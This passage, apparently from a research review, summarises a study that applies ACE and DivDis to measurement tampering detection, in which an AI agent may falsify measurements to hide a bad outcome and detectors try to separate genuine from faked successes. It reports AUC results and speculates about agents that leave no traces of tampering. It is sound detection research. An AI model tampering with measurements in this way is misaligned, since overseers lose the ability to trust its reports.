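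Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE and DivDis to language models, in a task called measurement tampering detection. An AI agent acts, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good. The measurements are always accurate on a trusted set of examples, but on an untrusted set the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. A detector must tell real successes from faked ones. The true outcome is the core feature, and the measured outcome is the spurious attribute. The researchers used two datasets from an existing benchmark, with models of 350 million and one billion parameters. A specialized probe trained to find evidence of tampering had the highest mean AUC over eight runs on both datasets, 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the first dataset and clearly beat the other two baselines on the second, where DivDis also beat them by a smaller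 margin. The diversification methods treated the untrusted examples as unlabeled and did not use the fact that each outcome had several measurements. Daniels and colleagues suggest that this could be an advantage against an agent skilled enough to leave no traces of failed tampering, though they did not test such an agent.
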